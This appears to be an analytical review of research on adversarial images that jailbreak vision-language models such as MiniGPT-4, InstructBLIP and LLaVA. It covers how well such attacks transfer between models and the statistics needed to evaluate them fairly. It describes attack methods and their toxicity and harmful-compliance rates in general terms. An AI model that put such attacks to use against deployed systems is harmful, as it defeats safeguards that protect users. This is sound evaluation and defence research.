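### Three models and four images from each

Qi and colleagues built four images on each of three VLMs from 2023 (MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA) and tested every image on the other two models. They used the same 1,225 prompts and "any attribute" rate as in their test on MiniGPT-4. They did not use these prompts to build the images, so a higher rate on another model is evidence that the attack transfers to that model even with new prompts.

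The paper's main table gives only the strongest of the four images for each pair of models, and with that image the rate rises for every pair. LLaVA's rate, for example, goes from 9.2% with an ordinary image to 17.9% with an image built on MiniGPT-4. The appendix has all 24 results. The table below lists the four rates in order, for images with pixel limits of 16, 32 and 64 and then with no limit.

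| Source → target | Ordinary image (%) | Four adversarial images (%) | Average rise (points) | Rise in main table (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5, 55.1, 56.5, 50.7 | 20.8 | 23.3 |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 37.2, 49.5, 52.4, 41.2 | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 33.7, 34.3, 35.5, 46.5 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9, 12.3, 11.6, 6.5 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
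| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6, 8.8, 10.1, 6.6 | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8, 29.7, 30.8, 31.5 | −0.6 | 10.0 |

Seven of the 24 rates are below the target model's baseline, so the paper's claim that the attacks consistently increase toxicity is true only of the selected images. The average rise is 13.9 points in the main table and 6.5 points across all 24 rates. In the last row, the four images barely changed MiniGPT-4's rate on average, but the main table shows a rise of 10 points.

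Most of this gap reflects real differences between the images, because with 1,225 prompts, chance would inflate the highest of four toxicity rates by only a percentage point or two. The highest rate is a fair estimate of what an attacker could achieve by trying all four images on the target and keeping the best.

An attacker who can't test images on the target would probably pick the one that did best on the source model. For MiniGPT-4, that is the image with a limit of 64, which raises LLaVA's rate by 2.4 points instead of 8.7. Choosing this way for all three source models gives an average rise of 5.6 points. An image's rank on the source model poorly predicts its rank on other models. Of the four images built on LLaVA, the one with a limit of 16 was the weakest on LLaVA and the strongest on MiniGPT-4.

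The size of the rise seems to depend on how closely the models are related. It averaged 15.5 points between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and 2 points in the four pairs that include LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use versions of the language model Vicuna, which stayed frozen (unchanged) when their developers added vision. They also have the same vision encoder, according to the safety benchmark *How Many Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023), also known as "Unicorns". The LLaVA model in this test has a different language model, LLaMA-2-Chat, and a different encoder.

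LLaMA-2-Chat also had more safety training than Vicuna, so LLaVA might simply be harder to attack. To check this, one can compare the transferred effect with the effect of images built on the target itself. Let $R_{A\to B}$ be the rate on model B with an image built on model A, and let $R_B$ be B's benign baseline. The share of the direct effect that transfers is

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{R_{A\to B}-R_B}{R_{B\to B}-R_B}$$

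Averaged over the four images, attacks built on LLaVA itself raised its toxicity rate by 37 points, more than direct attacks raised the rate of either other model. LLaVA is therefore easy to attack directly, but the images built on MiniGPT-4 produced only 8% of that rise when used on LLaVA. On InstructBLIP, the MiniGPT-4 images produced 83% of the rise caused by direct attacks.

The kind of toxicity changed too. With the strongest image from MiniGPT-4, LLaVA's profanity rate rose from 5.0% to 11.3%, but its rate of identity attacks rose only from zero to 0.3%, even though the image was made using sentences that abuse particular groups. The share of texts above the threshold for general toxicity rose from 5.5% to 8.5%. Much of the overall increase from 9.2% to 17.9% therefore consists of texts that Perspective flagged for other attributes, such as swearing or sexual content. On InstructBLIP,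 the strongest image from MiniGPT-4 nearly tripled the rate of identity attacks, from 3.2% to 9.2%.

### The Unicorns benchmark

Tu and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a wider range of models, 21 in total. They used images built on versions of the same three VLMs using Qi and colleagues' method. They also used Perspective with a threshold of 0.5.

On the source models, toxic outputs were about 2.1 times as likely with the adversarial images as with clean ones. Across all the models, the increase was only about 5%. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is 5 percentage points or a relative rise of 5%, but either would be small. The average also seems to include the source models, in which case the rise on the other models was smaller still. For GPT-4V, the one commercial model, the researchers reported a refusal rate but no toxicity rate, so its result can't be compared with the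 others.

A different attack in the same study transferred much better. It used images that mislead CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, about what they show. The researchers counted how often each VLM's description left out the main objects. For PandaGPT, which uses a different encoder, the omission rate rose from 21% with clean images to 64.5% with the attack images. For Fuyu, which has no separate vision encoder, it rose from 22.5% to 50.5%, while random noise raised it only to 28.5%. Perhaps it is easier to make a model the attack was not built on misread a picture than to make it write a particular kind of text.

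### Tests on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues studied when attack images transfer to other models. They tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they trained themselves. Most came from Prismatic, a family of models that differ in known ways, such as the vision encoder, language model or training data. This let the researchers change one part at a time.

The researchers built images using three sets of harmful requests and replies. Two of the sets had 416 pairs for building the images and 104 for testing. The third had about 48,000 for building and 12,000 for testing, on 51 topics, most of them crimes. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful). The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so an average of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that the model fulfilled 87.5% of the requests.

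As a second measure, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the harmful replies in the test set. They also tried two automatic classifiers but dropped them because the results often conflicted with the researchers' own judgement.

| Source | Target | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|
| One model (30 tried) | Other models, including some with the same encoder or language model | Little or no transfer |
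| Eight models at once (three groups) | Models outside the group | Little or no transfer |
| One model | Models with the same starting point and extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model | A model with the same starting point but an extra training stage | No transfer |
| One model | Later versions of the same model | Partial transfer that faded with training |
| Eight very similar models | A ninth very similar model | Strong transfer, except to the model with the extra stage |

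Every image worked on its own source model, and the images built on eight models worked on all eight with held-out requests. The evidence for universality is somewhat weaker than these results suggest, because many held-out requests may resemble those used to build the images. In one of the smaller sets, every target reply begins with "Sure" and restates the request. In the large set, a language model wrote up to 20 requests on each narrow subtopic, so a random split would put similar requests in both the construction and held-out sets. This similarity doesn't weaken the evidence against transfer, since familiar requests should only have made it easier for the images to work on a new model.

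Attacks sometimes failed to transfer even between very similar models. The extra training stage adjusts only the connector (also called the projector) before the rest of the training begins. Two models with identical starting parts no longer responded to the same attack image after one of them had gone through this stage. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the connector is important for transfer, but they have no precise definition of "highly similar", so they can't predict which pairs of models will share a weakness.

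They suggest that images may transfer badly because there are so many possible images. There are roughly $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, but nearly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the kind they used. With that much choice, it may be easy to find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight, without affecting any others. This would explain why building an image on eight models was no harder than building it on one, but they didn't test the idea directly.

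They also say that they haven't shown transfer to be impossible, and other attacks might do better. In 2026, Cui and colleagues reported that UltraBreak, an attack built on one model, raised the average share of held-out SafeBench requests that five other open models fulfilled from 41% to 71%, as judged by a language model. On a smaller mixed set, it raised the share for three commercial models from 20% to 32%.

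### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Qi and colleagues concluded that their images transfer to other models, while Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer extremely hard to achieve. Schaeffer's team explains the difference by saying that Qi's images made other models more toxic but did not get them to fulfil harmful requests.

The measures could produce this difference. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for help with emptying a pensioner's bank account. With an ordinary image, it writes 150 guides and politely refuses the other 850 requests. With an adversarial image, it writes the same 150 guides, but 100 of the refusals insult the user. The toxicity rate rises from zero to 10%, while the score for harmful and useful replies stays about the same. Making a model ruder may also be easier than getting it to give competent help with a crime, because rude text doesn't have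 to be accurate or even relevant.

But the difference in measures explains only part of the disagreement, since Tu and colleagues measured toxicity and still found little transfer. Qi and colleagues found an average rise of only 2 points in the pairs that include LLaVA, so much of the apparent conflict comes from reporting the strongest image for each pair. Across all images, both studies find little transfer between models that aren't closely related.

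Images transferred well between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an encoder or a language model wasn't enough for transfer. The results may differ because the studies measured transfer differently, but the studies also used different kinds of models. The language models in MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP were frozen during training, so they remained nearly the same as each other. Schaeffer and colleagues describe training that changes the language model along with the connector, so two VLMs that start from the same language model end up with different ones. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP may therefore be closer to the "highly similar" models, between which Schaeffer and colleagues also found partial transfer.

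The studies also differed in their material, since one used derogatory sentences and unfinished web text and the other used harmful requests and replies. A direct comparison would test the same images on the same target models with both kinds of prompt, then score every reply for toxicity and for harmful assistance. If the images built on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's toxicity rate but not its rate of harmful assistance, the choice of measure would explain the remaining disagreement. If they raised both rates, the similarity of the two models would be the better explanation.

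### What a transfer test should report

A transfer test needs a benign baseline for every target model. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the six open models fulfilled between 14% and 80% of the SafeBench requests with no attack, so a rate of 60% under attack could be a large rise or a large fall, depending on the model. In the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, a score of about 40% was a rise of 25 points for one model with extra training data, but only 10 points for the model that had trained longest, because its baseline was about 30%.

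A missing baseline can make an attack seem to transfer when it has no effect. In 2024, Niu and colleagues claimed that their images transferred to several VLMs, but they didn't report success rates without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the published success rate on LLaVA, about 25%, is roughly what they found for their own models with no attack. When they gave LLaVA the prompt from one of Niu and colleagues' examples of successful transfer, without any image, the reply was almost the same as the published one. Niu and colleagues had also counted any reply that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, so even nonsense would have counted.

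A paper should give the results for every version of the attack on every target and explain how the researchers chose the version they emphasise. If they chose it by its results on the target, they should measure it again on new prompts. A version chosen using only the source model shows what an attacker with no access to the target could achieve. The toxicity rate for an attack built directly on the target is also useful, if available, because it shows whether a small rise in toxicity from the transferred attack comes from poor transfer or from a target that is hard to attack.

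Averages across target models can hide large effects on individual models. When Cui and colleagues reran the method of Qi and colleagues with Qwen2-VL as the source, the other five models fulfilled 41.5% of the SafeBench requests on average, compared with 40.6% without an attack. But the rate rose by 22 percentage points on one model and fell by 23 on another.

An average also depends on how many of the targets are close relatives of the source. In the three-model test, the rate rose by an average of 15.5 points on close relatives and 2 points on other models. With those increases, the average across ten targets would be 4.7 points if two were close relatives and 12.8 if eight were. The number of targets can mislead for the same reason. The 21 models in the Unicorns benchmark include four versions each of MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which were also the three sources.

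The paper should name the exact versions of the vision encoder, connector and language model in each source and target model. It should also report which parts stayed frozen during training and how much training data the models share. This information is often secret for commercial models. A tester can still measure whether an attack image works on such a model, but can't tell whether a success comes from a weakness that many models share or from a hidden similarity to the source model.

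## Sampling error and fair comparison

In the tests on three models, images built on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's toxicity rate by 2.9 points on average. A rise that small could be a weak effect of the images, or it could be due to chance and disappear in a repeat of the test with other prompts.

### Four sources of variation

A measured toxicity rate depends on the prompts the tester drew, the words the model sampled, the image the attacker built, and the scorer that judged the replies. Running the test three times with the same prompts, image and scorer changes only the model's words, so the standard deviation over those runs leaves out variation from the other three.

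Qi and colleagues give a standard deviation of this kind with each of their Perspective and Detoxify rates. For example, MiniGPT-4's rate with an ordinary image is 34.8 ± 1.6%. The 1.6 describes only how much three repeats on the same 1,225 prompts differed, so it isn't a margin of error.

The paper doesn't explain what changed between repeats, and for some attacks more than the model's sampled replies may have varied. If each run draws one reply per prompt and nothing else varies, the true standard deviation of a rate near 60% is at most about 1.4 points. InstructBLIP's rate with its strongest image is 61.3 ± 4.9%, and resampling alone would almost never produce that much spread across three runs. Perhaps the researchers built a new image for each run, though they don't report doing so. That would fit the result for the ordinary image, which didn't have to be built and gave a standard deviation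 of only 0.5 points on the same model. On MiniGPT-4, however, the rates for adversarial images built for that model varied no more than resampling would predict.

The scorer's errors can bias every score in the same direction, so adding prompts doesn't average them out. The errors can also differ between attributes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 2020 prompts, the distribution of threat scores had shifted by about 0.19 and the distribution of toxicity scores by about 0.10. Comparing threat rates from different years is therefore especially risky.

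Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that error bars don't make it fair to compare unlike things. Their example is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Adding patients would make both survival rates more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair. The same problem arises when one attack gets fifty attempts per prompt and another gets one.

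### The interval around one rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. If a tester draws one reply for each of n prompts and measures a rate $\hat R$, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}},\qquad \hat R\pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

A rate of 34.8% on 1,225 prompts has a standard error of 1.36 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.7 points (32.1% to 37.5%). If each prompt always gets the same verdict when rerun, as with model B, all of this uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Otherwise, some of it comes from the model's random sampling. For the team whose image succeeded on 9 of 20 held-out prompts, the rate is 45% and the interval is about ±22 points.

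Someone who cares only about these exact 1,225 prompts can ignore the error from drawing them and use the spread between runs. Most readers also want to know about other prompts, so they need to include that error. The interval still covers only prompts that would have passed the selection for the "challenging" subset.

### Several replies to one prompt

Three runs on 1,225 prompts produce 3,675 replies, but these carry less information than replies to 3,675 different prompts would. If a prompt drew an insult the first time, it's more likely than most to draw one again. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a toxic reply to prompt i, and R the average of these chances. The correlation between two replies to the same prompt is

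$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{R(1-R)}$$

It is 0 for model A, where every prompt carries the same risk, and 1 for model B. With k replies per prompt, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,675 replies are equivalent to 3,675 / 2, or about 1,840, independent replies. The interval around 34.8% is then ±2.2 points, compared with ±1.5 if all the replies are treated as independent. The 0.5 is only illustrative, since estimating ρ requires the score of each reply.

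| Replies per prompt | Total replies | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,225 | 1,225 | ±2.7 points |
| 3 | 3,675 | 1,838 | ±2.2 points |
| 10 | 12,250 | 2,227 | ±2.0 points |
| 25 | 30,625 | 2,356 | ±1.9 points |

The effective sample size can't exceed n/ρ, which is 2,450 here, however many replies the tester draws to these prompts. Doubling the number of prompts would raise it as much as drawing infinitely many replies to the existing ones.

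Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove the randomness of sampling. In his example, the chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Always taking the likelier answer turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions and leaves the total variance unchanged. Greedy decoding can also change the average, and it measures a model that behaves differently from one that samples its answers.

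Decoding settings also affect ρ. Chouldechova and colleagues attacked a language model with 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). The average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success chances of individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose. At low temperatures, each prompt probably succeeds nearly always or nearly never, so repeated replies to the same prompt add little information.

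Different prompts can be correlated too, if they are translations or rewordings of each other. The remedy is a clustered standard error. Let $y_i$ be 1 if text i is toxic and 0 if it isn't, and let N be the total number of texts. The tester adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster c before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\hat R)\Big)^2}$$

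A cluster adds more to the error when its texts all deviate in the same direction, because the deviations add up instead of cancelling. If each cluster is a whole family of prompts with all its replies, the formula accounts for correlation between replies to the same prompt and between prompts in the same family.

The correction can be large. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, Miller found a clustered standard error 1.9 times the simple one. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large. That threefold increase came from questions that shared a passage, although *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. Three replies per prompt can raise the standard error by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting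 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### A category with three instructions

In the human evaluation by Qi and colleagues, the category for hostility to humanity seems to have only three instructions, with ten replies to each. The paper doesn't give the category sizes, so they are inferred from its percentages. The 50.1% reported for violence with the ordinary image doesn't quite fit the inferred 15 instructions, for which the closest possible figure is 50.0% (75 of 150 replies). Results on the same instructions in *IDEATOR* (2024) fit the same sizes with five replies to each instruction, and counting the published list of instructions would show the actual sizes.

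If the inference is right, the image with no pixel limit raised the number of harmful replies for hostility to humanity from 6 out of 30 to 19 out of 30 (63%). Treating the 30 replies as independent gives an interval of ±17 points around the 63%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are about as informative as 5.5 independent replies, and the interval grows to roughly ±40 points. That is probably still too narrow, because the formula assumes many prompts.

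The largest rise the paper quotes for any category, 53.3 points, is for hostility to humanity, which has only three instructions. If the image had no effect, and each instruction's rate were as likely to fall as to rise, all three would still move in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. A test that counts only directions needs at least six instructions before any result can be significant at the usual 5% level.

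### Comparing two images on the same prompts

Some prompts are risky with any picture, and a comparison can remove this shared variation by subtracting prompt by prompt. If $d_i$ is the difference between the toxic shares with the two images for prompt i, and $\bar d$ is the average difference, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose a tester draws two replies to each of 1,225 prompts, one with an ordinary photograph and one with an altered one. Both replies are toxic for 326 prompts, only the reply with the ordinary photograph is toxic for 100, and only the reply with the altered one is toxic for 144. The toxicity rates are 34.8% and 38.4%, a difference of 3.6 points. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples gives an interval for the difference from −0.2 to 7.4 points, which includes zero. Pairing the replies by prompt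 gives an interval from 1.1 to 6.1 points, so the altered image probably raises the rate.

Pairing also matters when there are few prompts, and an exact test is then safer than the formula. The team's image got toxic continuations from 9 of 20 held-out prompts, and the photograph from 2. If those 2 are among the 9, seven prompts changed from harmless to toxic and none changed from toxic to harmless. If the image had no effect, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 1.6%. If the 2 are not among the 9, nine prompts became toxic and two became harmless, and the chance is 6.5%. The published rates are 45% and 10% in both cases, so readers need the results for each prompt.

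The same reasoning shows how many prompts a test needs. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate,

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{\delta^2}$$

With a variance of about 0.2, as in the example above, detecting a difference of 10 points takes roughly 155 prompts, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes roughly 1,700. A team with 40 held-out prompts can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example that comes to 969. His example seems to contain a mistake, because he assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores but uses a variance that fits a correlation of one third. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 730 questions.

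For statistics without a simple formula, such as the expected maximum toxicity or a ratio of two rates, the tester can use a bootstrap. The tester draws 1,225 prompts at random with replacement from the original 1,225, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of each drawn prompt's replies under every condition. The tester then recalculates the statistic, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

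The bootstrap has to resample whole prompts, or whole families of prompts, because resampling single replies would treat them as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions for this reason, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. A bootstrap can't make up for a tiny sample, though, since three instructions yield only ten different resamples.

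One can test the whole procedure by comparing two fresh sets of replies to the same ordinary photograph. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero in only about one check in twenty. If the intervals exclude zero much more often than that, the standard errors are too small.

### Many attributes and many models

Qi and colleagues compared each of five attacks on MiniGPT-4 with the ordinary image on seven measures from Perspective and seven from Detoxify, for a total of 70 comparisons. If none of the attacks had any effect, we would still expect three or four of these comparisons to be significant at the 5% level.

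The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Each of the 70 is then tested at about 0.07%, so a difference must reach 3.4 standard errors instead of 2 to count as significant. Holm's method keeps the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/70, the next smallest with 0.05/69 and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

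The main result passes easily because a rise of 32 points is many times its standard error, but smaller rises may not. The image with a limit of 32 raised sexually explicit text from 12.2% to 14.9%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs and no pairing, that rise is about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant in a single test but not as one of 70 tests. Both corrections are somewhat too strict here because the measures overlap. A team can avoid most of the penalty by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the general toxicity rate of the final image on the held-out set, and presenting the rest as exploratory.

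Rankings involve even more comparisons. The 21 models in the Unicorns benchmark form 210 pairs, so about ten pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally toxic. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fits one statistical model to the scores of all the language models at once. After testing this on six language models, Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about rank need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

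### When no reply is toxic

Qi and colleagues report an identity attack rate of "0 ± 0" for LLaVA with an ordinary image. The standard error formula also gives zero when the measured rate is zero, but that does not mean the model never produces identity attacks.

If the true rate is R, the chance that none of n independent prompts yields a toxic reply is $(1-R)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

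$$(1-R)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,225 prompts the bound is about 0.25%, or one reply in 400. Running the same prompts three times doesn't justify lowering it to 3/3,675, because each prompt may produce a toxic reply either every time or never, as with model B. To show that a rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 different prompts with no toxic replies.

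*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same logic to safety tests in general and calculates that 299 prompts are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at this level of confidence. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible rates, one half the other. By that method, a clean result on 1,225 prompts is strong evidence against common toxicity but weak evidence about rare toxicity. It lowers the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of nearly 500, but the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by a factor of less than 2.

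### One adversarial image is a sample of one

A team needs several images from a method to draw a conclusion about it, no matter how narrow the interval around one image's toxicity rate is.

Suppose a team repeats the construction from five different starting points and tests each image on the same 1,000 held-out prompts. The rates are 22%, 35%, 45%, 52% and 66%. Each is accurate to about ±3 points, but their standard deviation is 17 points. The average is 44%, with a 95% interval of about ±21 points after allowing for the small number of images. If the team had built only the third image, it would have reported 45% ± 3 without being able to tell how typical that result was.

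With m images and n prompts, and leaving aside the model's random sampling, the variance of the average rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variance between images and the variance between prompts. Extra prompts shrink only the second term. In this example, five images on 200 prompts each would say much more about the method than one image on 1,000 prompts, for the same number of replies. Building the images costs more, which is probably why few teams do it.

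The four images that Qi and colleagues built on each model don't fill this gap, since each had a different pixel limit, and the one without a limit also started from random noise instead of the panda photograph. Their results still hint that chance affects the outcome. A looser limit permits every image that a tighter one does, so the best attainable attack can't get weaker as the limit loosens. On InstructBLIP, though, the measured rate fell from 61.3% with the tightest limit to 55.7% with none. The large spread between runs could explain the fall, but so could the way the images were built, which was to make certain sentences more likely, not to maximise the toxicity rate. Building the image several times at one limit would show how much the outcome depends on the starting point.

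### Absolute and relative rises

When a rise in the toxicity rate is too large to be due to chance, a tester can report it as an absolute or a relative rise. The absolute rise is the rate under attack minus the benign baseline, and the relative rise is the rate under attack divided by that baseline. The two measures can rank two models differently, as they do for the image that Qi and colleagues built on MiniGPT-4 with a pixel limit of 16.

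| Target model | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 23.3 points | 1.7 times |
| LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 8.7 points | 1.9 times |

InstructBLIP looks more vulnerable by the absolute rise and LLaVA by the relative one, but the first ranking is more secure. If we count one reply per prompt and ignore the pairing, the gap between the absolute rises is 14.6 points, give or take 4.7. The intervals for the relative rises, 1.5 to 1.8 for InstructBLIP and 1.6 to 2.4 for LLaVA, overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance.

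The absolute rise is usually more useful because it gives the number of extra toxic replies per hundred, although a high baseline limits how large it can be. The relative rise is better for showing how strongly an attack shifts a rare behaviour, but it becomes unstable as the baseline approaches zero. If a model gives one toxic reply to 1,225 prompts with an ordinary image and five with an adversarial one, the adversarial rate is 5 times the baseline. One more toxic reply at baseline would reduce that ratio to 2.5, while the absolute rise would fall from 0.33 to 0.24 percentage points.
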